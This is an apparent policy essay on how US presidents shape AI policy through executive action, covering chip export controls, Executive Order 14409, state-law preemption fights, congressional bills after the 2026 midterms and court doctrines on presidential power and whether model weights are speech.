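*Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell 1999) argues that presidents gain power by acting first and leaving Congress to respond. Opponents who want to reverse a president's action have to win in committee, win on the floor of both chambers and override a veto, while the president's allies can preserve the action by blocking them at any one of these stages.

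Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strictly the government controls AI exports. The 100 senators' preferences are spread evenly along it, the President prefers 9, and the current policy is 4.5. Each senator votes for whichever policy is closer to their own preference. A bill to tighten the controls slightly would get 55 votes, from the senators above 4.5. It needs 60, so it fails even though the President and most senators want it.

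If the President can tighten the controls himself, he no longer needs the support of 60 senators. He only has to keep 67 senators from overriding his veto of a bill to loosen the controls again. He can therefore move the policy as far as about 6.7, because beyond that point 67 senators would prefer something looser. This moves the policy 2.2 points closer to the 9 he wants, whereas Congress would have left it unchanged.

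A President can also limit a loss by acting first. If the policy starts at 8, Congress can pass a bill over his veto that moves it to about 5.4, because the senator whose vote decides the override, at 6.7, is 1.3 points from both policies. If the President relaxes the policy to 6.7 before Congress acts, no looser bill can get the 67 votes needed for an override, so he gives up 1.3 points instead of 2.6.

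Moe and Howell's model has no 60-vote requirement. Without one, Congress would move the policy from 4.5 to 5, the position of its middle member, and the President would sign the bill. The filibuster therefore makes acting alone more valuable to the President than it is in their model. Moe and Howell think such models understate presidential power, because members of Congress care more about their own voters than about defending Congress as an institution. They cite a finding that Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of vetoes.

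The example assumes that the President has the legal power to change the policy. He has a great deal of that power over chip exports but much less over most other parts of AI policy. *Anticipating unilateralism* (2020), a political science paper, describes how President Clinton restricted smoking in buildings the executive branch owned or leased after the Senate abandoned major tobacco legislation. Similarly, the President can set rules for agencies' own use of AI through OMB, but he cannot enact a law covering all developers without Congress.

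Public opinion may also restrain presidents more than the model implies. The Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone* describes research by Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner, who found that major executive actions are fairly rare because presidents worry about how the public will react. It also describes Jon Rogowski's finding that presidents use many tools besides executive orders, especially when the other party controls Congress.

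### A bill and a rule on remote computing

The Remote Access Security Act and the November 2026 BIS rule both address Chinese companies that rent computing power they cannot import. The bill's sponsor, New York Republican Mike Lawler, said "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items," according to Capitol Releases.

Few House members opposed the bill. A committee approved it 51 to 0 in April 2025, two days after Lawler introduced it, according to FastDemocracy's *Remote Access Security Act*. The full House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, after almost 14 minutes of debate. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) notes that all 22 opponents were Republicans. The Senate received the bill the next day, and in June Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* listed no later action. Senators could stop the bill by not acting on it, without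 having to vote against it.

BIS put its own rule into effect within three days of filing it. The two measures only partly overlap.

| | Remote Access Security Act | BIS rule of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it controls | A foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network | Advanced chips and servers, including their use in data centers |
| Kinds of item | Goods, software and technology | Advanced computing hardware and related software and technology |
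| Main condition | Use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy | Large-scale computing for companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries, or shipment to one of five countries |
| Operator that keeps serving a customer without new chips | BIS could require a license | BIS threatens future export restrictions |
| Next step | The Senate must pass it, the President must sign it and BIS must write rules | Already in force |

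According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bill includes a condition about serious risk. The bill covers software and technology as well as chips, so it might also have given Commerce a firmer basis for restricting foreigners' use of Anthropic's models.

The executive was also slower than the three days suggest. BIS could have controlled the chips in foreign data centers without waiting for Congress, but it did not act until 22 months into Trump's second term, ten months after the House vote. It filed the rule 13 days after Trump's party lost control of Congress in the midterm elections. Morrison Foerster notes that the filing came amid predictions of intense congressional oversight. Officials may have wanted a rule in place before Democratic committee chairs could ask why there was none, though the timing is only weak evidence of motive.

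### The fight over state AI laws

The President has much less power over state laws than over chip exports. A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws, but an executive order cannot do this by itself.

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, not the 60 votes required to end a filibuster. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Not all 99 opposed it. Senator Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But the moratorium failed even though it did not need 60 votes, so the filibuster cannot explain every failure in Congress.

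In November 2025, Republicans were again promoting a ban on state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They tried to add it to the annual defense bill and failed.

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that put indirect pressure on the states. He told the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission to consider federal policies that might override state rules, and told his advisers to prepare a bill for Congress.

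Issuing the order was easier than passing the moratorium because the order achieved much less. It did not suspend any state law, and by asking for a bill, Trump in effect admitted that he needed Congress. Legislators were still offering to override state laws in June and September 2026, which they would have had little reason to do if the order had already overridden them.

### Staff, budgets and speed

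An existing agency can start carrying out a President's instructions with the staff it already has. Commerce, for example, didn't need a statute to create the office that became CAISI. A new agency would have to hire staff and set up its own procedures, and existing departments might resist losing responsibilities to it.

But existing employees already have other work, and a President cannot provide new money by executive order. In Executive Order 14409, Trump told officials to hire more cybersecurity specialists through the U.S. Tech Force, a program launched in December 2025. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* reported that the program had brought in just 10 employees by late May. A statute does not guarantee money either. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS more work without authorizing new funding.

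Speed is a stronger advantage, particularly when a new model creates an immediate risk. In June 2026, Commerce restricted Anthropic's models within hours, which no legislature could have done. Acting that quickly meant officials did not have to persuade anyone beforehand, but they then spent more than two weeks dealing with the consequences.

### National security and support from both parties

Measures aimed at China or at hackers often win votes from both parties, as the House vote on remote access showed. Executive Order 14409 also drew some support from Democrats. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

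This support is weaker when officials use security powers against an American company. Members of both parties questioned the letter to Anthropic. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called Executive Order 14409 a step in the right direction but told O'Brien that it gave the NSA director too much discretion. He thought the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

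Politicians of both parties also agree on security more than voters do. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. They differed more on competition with other countries, one of the main arguments for export controls.

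A policy that officials justify on security grounds may not address what worries people most. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Chip licenses and a classified test of hacking ability would do little about that threat.

### The order Trump refused to sign in May

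The drafting of Executive Order 14409 is the best evidence that advisers and companies can block executive action too. Work on the order followed Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of its first Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell were worried enough to call an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks.

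The White House planned a signing ceremony for May 21, and several AI companies intended to send executives. Trump canceled it because he disliked parts of the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Defense One reported that officials dropped this version after the industry complained of overregulation.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reported that the cancellation followed the involvement of David Sacks, who no longer held his White House post but still advised Trump. Trump was also unenthusiastic about the order. White House staff, Sacks and Trump discussed a new version on June 1, and people in the industry said negotiations were still going on the next morning. Trump signed it that day without a ceremony.

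According to Axios' source, Sacks secured several changes.

- Developers would give the government 30 days of access before release. An earlier outline had asked for 90.
- Testing would be voluntary, although some officials had wanted to make it mandatory.
- The order would cover only advanced models.
- Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, also pushed for the clause that rules out using the order's testing section to create mandatory licensing.

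It is less clear how much Trump's refusal itself changed. O'Brien could not immediately tell how much the final text differed from the May 21 version, which people had already described as voluntary. The 90-day period comes from an outline that may predate that version, so officials could have already shortened the period when Trump canceled the ceremony.

Still, the final order was weaker than some officials wanted, and nobody outside the administration had to win a vote to weaken it. Moe and Howell treat the President as one person with one preferred policy, but in this case he depended on advisers who disagreed, and companies had access to at least some of them. A bill would have faced similar lobbying, but hearings and recorded votes would have made more of it public.

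Trump signed the order only 12 days after refusing the earlier version, because the people who objected could settle their differences with him directly. By contrast, opponents of a bill can wait for Congress to adjourn.

Voluntary terms softened the industry's opposition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order, and the White House reassured developers that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models." The companies' approval is weak evidence of how they would react to a binding rule, since they could still decline a particular test under the order.

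### What voters want

Most Americans want stricter rules than the executive has adopted. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 9 percent opposed it. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

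Demand for AI regulation seems to be growing. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent of respondents wanted more regulation in October, up six points from December 2025. Navigator is a progressive polling group, but its figure for Republicans, 61 percent, matches the one from Reuters/Ipsos.

These polls suggest that voter opposition to a law is not the reason presidents act alone on AI. Voters do not seem especially pleased with executive action. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57 percent said his administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, and 54 percent said the same of Congress.

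Large majorities have not forced Congress to act, probably because few people vote on the issue. Navigator found that AI was still secondary to inflation and the economy. This fits Moe and Howell's view that legislators act when organized or intensely interested constituents push them. The polls also measure support for general principles. Someone who supports "independent safety standards" may oppose a particular bill after hearing who would set the standards and what they would cost. And in the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

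### Federal bills after the midterms

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on frontier models, although members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The main proposals differ in how much they would require of developers and whether they would override state laws.

| Proposal | Duties for developers | State laws | Last known stage |
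| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Mandatory evaluation by DOE | No general override | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks | Three-year ban on laws targeting model development | House draft released in June 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care, with federal power to block unsafe models | Override | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

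Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their draft AI bill two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes the bill's main terms. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

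*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a tougher Senate draft that suggests a possible bargain, in which Democrats would get binding safety rules and Republicans would get one national standard. Each side would have to accept something it has resisted, and Trump would still have to sign the bill.

The midterm elections on November 3 strengthened the Democrats but did not give them enough votes to act alone. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published the day after the election, projected up to 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. With those numbers, Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

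Democrats plan to introduce bills on independent testing, companies' liability for harm and the electricity costs of data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, campaigned for an independent AI agency. Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules, so these bills are unlikely to become law while he is in office.

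From January, Democrats will have other ways to influence policy. As committee chairs, they can compel AI executives to testify. They could also attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year, such as the defense authorization bill. Trump could still veto such a bill, but that would also reject everything else in it. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, says the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate," according to Claims Journal. He thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

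## How executive measures fare in court and under the next president

A court can block a measure that a president takes without new legislation, and the next president can revoke it. Judges have had few chances to rule on the AI measures of 2025 and 2026. The two main rulings on Anthropic's supply chain designation conflict, and the Commerce Department withdrew its letter on Anthropic's models before any court decided whether the letter was lawful. Whether similar measures survive in court therefore depends mostly on general tests from cases about steel, fishing, student loans and tariffs.

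### How courts test presidential power

In April 1952, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court blocked him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Judges still use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. Several justices counted it against Truman that Congress had rejected a similar seizure power in 1947.

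Administrations have cited a statute for nearly every AI measure that binds companies, so most disputes would be about what the statute means. For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may still give weight to a view that an agency has held consistently, and they must respect discretion that Congress clearly granted, for example in a law that lets an agency do what is "appropriate." On factual questions, such as how dangerous a technology is, judges still often defer to national security officials.

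Under the major questions doctrine, the government also needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. In 2023 the Court used the doctrine to reject President Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion in student loans under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules.

### The tariff ruling

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the emergency powers in IEEPA do not let the President impose tariffs. Trump had relied on the power to "regulate" imports. The majority answered that IEEPA lists nine kinds of action without mentioning tariffs or duties, and that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. IEEPA's power to regulate also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax.

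Only three of the six (Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett) also relied on the major questions doctrine, and they refused to make an exception for emergency laws. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, while the dissenters would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine. So no majority applied the doctrine to a foreign policy measure. Even Roberts limited his answer to tariffs and left open how the doctrine applies to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs."

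The ruling strengthens the case against the 15 percent of revenue that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay on chip sales to China, because ECRA gives Commerce a power to regulate but, like IEEPA, no express power to tax. It poses less of a threat to the 25 percent import duty on H200s. Trump imposed that duty under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which the Court distinguished from IEEPA because section 232 explicitly mentions duties.

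### A worldwide license requirement for using a model

If Commerce sent a developer another letter like the one from June 2026, which barred foreigners anywhere from using a model without a license, the government would say that Congress authorized the letter in ECRA. That is true only if using the model is an export.

After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether a chatbot's reply counts as an export. Judges give more weight to an agency's view if it has been consistent, which would hurt the government's case because BIS had told companies since 2009 that cloud computing was outside its rules. Rozenshtein called the framework for the June letter "facially plausible," unlike the supply chain designation, but doubted that it could justify a ban on all foreign access.

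The developer would do better to rely on the ordinary meaning of "export" than on the major questions doctrine, since all six justices in the tariff majority agreed on a textual argument. The doctrine offers some support, because the letter had no precedent and a power to license every foreign user of American software would affect a huge industry. But the government could reply that it restricted two models for 18 days, and that export controls belong to foreign affairs.

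Procedure would be the developer's biggest problem. Because ECRA exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act, the developer would have to argue that Commerce acted outside its powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited such claims to cases in which an agency has gone entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. ECRA does not expressly exclude remote use from what counts as an export. A judge could therefore think that Commerce had misread the law and still let the letter stand. Constitutional claims do not face this limit, which makes free speech arguments more important.

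A startup like Legion LegalTech that won in court might regain its own access while other customers stayed locked out. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions that protect people who are not parties to the case. The government can also end a case by withdrawing its letter, although judges sometimes continue if the same dispute is likely to recur and would end before a court could decide it.

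### A duty to report large training runs

A new version of Biden's reporting requirement would be easier to defend in court. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President collect information as he considers "appropriate," a word that leaves him discretion even after *Loper Bright*. The major questions doctrine would probably not apply, because a report costs little compared with a large training run and does not stop anyone from training or selling a model.

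The government would still have to connect the reports to its work under the act. That is easy for questions about computing capacity, which resemble BIS's older industry surveys, and harder for ongoing reports on red-teaming.

Developers could also object that the reporting duty forces them to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and treats California as an early test. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law, which required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Courts are more willing to accept requirements to state facts, such as how much computing power a company used and who holds the model's weights. An assessment of whether the model is dangerous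 is closer to an opinion. Confidential reports to Commerce would also interfere less with a company's public speech than published statements would.

### Are model weights speech?

A license requirement for publishing weights would raise a different First Amendment question, which lawyers trace to a 1990s dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export license. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that a district judge agreed with Bernstein in 1996 that his code was speech. Three years later, an appeals panel held that the license was a "prior restraint," a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and that it lacked the necessary safeguards. The panel limited its ruling to source code. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion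 to rehear the case, and the government loosened its encryption rules, so the opinion never became binding precedent.

Two other appeals courts soon agreed that source code can be speech but allowed regulation of what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

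EFF, a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, applied the 1990s cases to the controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Barthold (2026), another supporter of protection, argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment covers AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and because developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. If he is right, a ban on publishing weights would cut people off from protected material. An article in Lawfare goes further and argues that language models are themselves "pure speech." On that view, a restriction would have to survive strict scrutiny, so the government would need to show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

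The main reply is that weights are tools. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that no human writes or can read weights, so they do not carry a message from one person to another. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein 2024) likewise describes them as mainly instructions for machines. The law professor Peter Salib compares AI systems to loudspeakers, which get some protection because people use them to speak, but less than speech itself. On this view, courts would apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a restriction to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and to burden speech no more than necessary. For example, a state can ban outdoor fires in a dry year even though the ban also stops protesters from burning effigies.

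A recent ruling supports this reply. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about files for 3D-printing guns, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous appeals court on February 12, 2026, that "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" falls outside the First Amendment. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), in the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, describes the court's new five-factor test for deciding when the First Amendment covers code. In August, Defense Distributed (2026), the company behind the files, asked the Supreme Court to decide the question, arguing that appeals courts disagree about it.

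The tool argument is stronger for most commercial releases, because customers download weights to run them. But it does not fit a university team that publishes weights alongside a paper so that other researchers can examine the model and test the paper's claims. That expressive use looks much more like Bernstein's situation than like a gun file. A license rule covering both kinds of release would be vulnerable, at least as applied to the researchers.

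The law may stay uncertain for years, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes a way to act in the meantime. He argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system for them should have First Amendment protections anyway. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that the Supreme Court has required when officials license speech:

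- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

Commerce's June 2026 letter would have failed this test badly. Lutnick set no deadline and no standard that Anthropic could meet, and left the company to apply for a license. These safeguards would slow the government somewhat, but they would make a license system much more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech.

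Even with safeguards, a court might apply strict scrutiny to a test that blocks a model for giving instructions on biological weapons, because the test depends on the content of the model's answers. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban even training that taught terrorist groups to use the law peacefully, without proof that an attack was imminent. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the justices with the deciding votes looked for direct and immediate harm before they would stop publication, and a forecast about future models would rarely meet that standard.

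### What survived of Executive Order 14110

The next president can revoke even a lawful executive measure. Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. Three days later, he ordered his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, agencies had essentially finished the tasks in Biden's order by then, so the revocation itself changed little.

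Published guidance survived best. In the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), Biden told NIST to write a companion to its AI risk framework for generative AI, and NIST published it in July 2024. Companies can now defend themselves under Texas's AI law by following that document. A Republican state has therefore given legal effect to a product of the order that Trump revoked, and no president can undo that by signing an order.

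The AI Safety Institute survived, renamed CAISI, because it did not depend on Biden's executive order. Americans for Responsible Innovation explains that Commerce created the institute under older powers, although the department announced it a day after Biden signed the order. The institute's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also outlasted the order, because both sides still found them useful.

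Trump told OMB to revise Biden's two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and OMB replaced them 70 days later. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found that the new versions largely reaffirmed the old strategy. Agencies kept their Chief AI Officers, AI inventories and a list of required safeguards for the riskiest uses. These were established practices by then, and Congress had separately required the inventories.

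By contrast, the developers' reporting duty lapsed, as AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* notes. The duty placed a continuing burden on private companies, which had no reason to keep reporting, and Commerce had not finished the rule that would have established it separately from the order that created it. That order therefore had a much more lasting effect inside the government than on the government's relations with developers.

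A new president sometimes keeps the last one's measures. Biden kept Trump's emergency orders on foreign technology (2019) and cloud customers (2021), and Trump kept the core of Biden's chip controls but dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. Measures aimed at China or foreign hackers seem to last longer because both parties want them.

### Speed, durability and openness

| Instrument | Time to issue | Time to undo | Exposure to courts | Openness to the public |
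| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order | Days to months | One day | Low for instructions to agencies; high for duties on companies without a statute | Published, but drafted in private |
| OMB memorandum | About five months for Biden's 2024 memo on AI use | 70 days for that memo | Low, because it gives the public no rights | Published |
| Ordinary regulation | Months to years | Usually months to years | High | Public comments before it takes effect |
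| Interim final rule under ECRA | Months to draft, then days to take effect | One day to stop enforcing; 18 months to remove the AI Diffusion Rule's text | Fairly low | Published, with comments afterwards |
| Is-informed letter | Hours to days | One day | Fairly low, and it may end before a ruling | Confidential |
| Contract term | Weeks to months | When the parties amend or end the contract | Moderate | Standard clauses usually public, negotiated terms often not |
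| Testing agreement | Weeks to months | Usually when either side withdraws | Very low | Announced, but with few details |
| Statute, for comparison | Often years | Another statute | Mainly constitutional challenges | Public text and recorded votes |

Judges can protect a policy as well as block it. In 2020 the Supreme Court stopped Trump from ending a program for immigrants who had arrived as children, because officials had not explained their decision properly. ECRA's procedural exemption removes most of that protection from export rules, because it shields the government from lawsuits both when BIS issues a chip rule and when the next administration drops one.

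Secrecy probably also makes a measure less durable. Companies, states and researchers can build on a published standard and will defend it when a new administration arrives. The unpublished testing framework of August 2026 has few such users. A president who takes office in January 2029 could drop it without most people knowing what had ended.

### Is easy reversal a defect?

Critics argue that executive action makes policy unstable, because companies cannot plan around rules that may disappear and agencies waste time rebuilding what they have dismantled. Techdirt describes Trump's 2026 testing plan as more or less the one Biden's administration worked out in 2023. This comparison overlooks differences such as the NSA's leading role, but both administrations ended up seeking early information about powerful models.

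Defenders can answer that AI changes too quickly for permanent rules. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow, and a threshold set by statute could be even harder to correct. Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, was only a rough guide to which models were dangerous. Executive measures are also easy to reverse, which limits the damage from mistakes. Commerce withdrew its letter to Anthropic in 18 days, while a badly written law might have kept the models offline for years.

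This is a good reason to let officials adjust rules as they learn more, but a weaker reason to let whole programs end when a new president takes office. Trump revoked the reporting duty on his first day, before his advisers had reviewed what it had produced. Less than 17 months later, he invited developers to show the government their models before release. If a developer published dangerous weights during such a gap, no later rule could reverse the release.

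Congress can write the lasting parts of a policy into law and leave an agency to adjust the parts that need to change. In ECRA, it set the basic power and the penalties but left the thresholds to BIS. The chip controls have lasted under two presidents, although BIS has rewritten the details almost every year. ECRA still gives a president broad discretion, which Trump used to reopen sales of the H200 to China. A law on frontier models could limit that discretion by requiring public reasons and judicial review whenever officials change a threshold.
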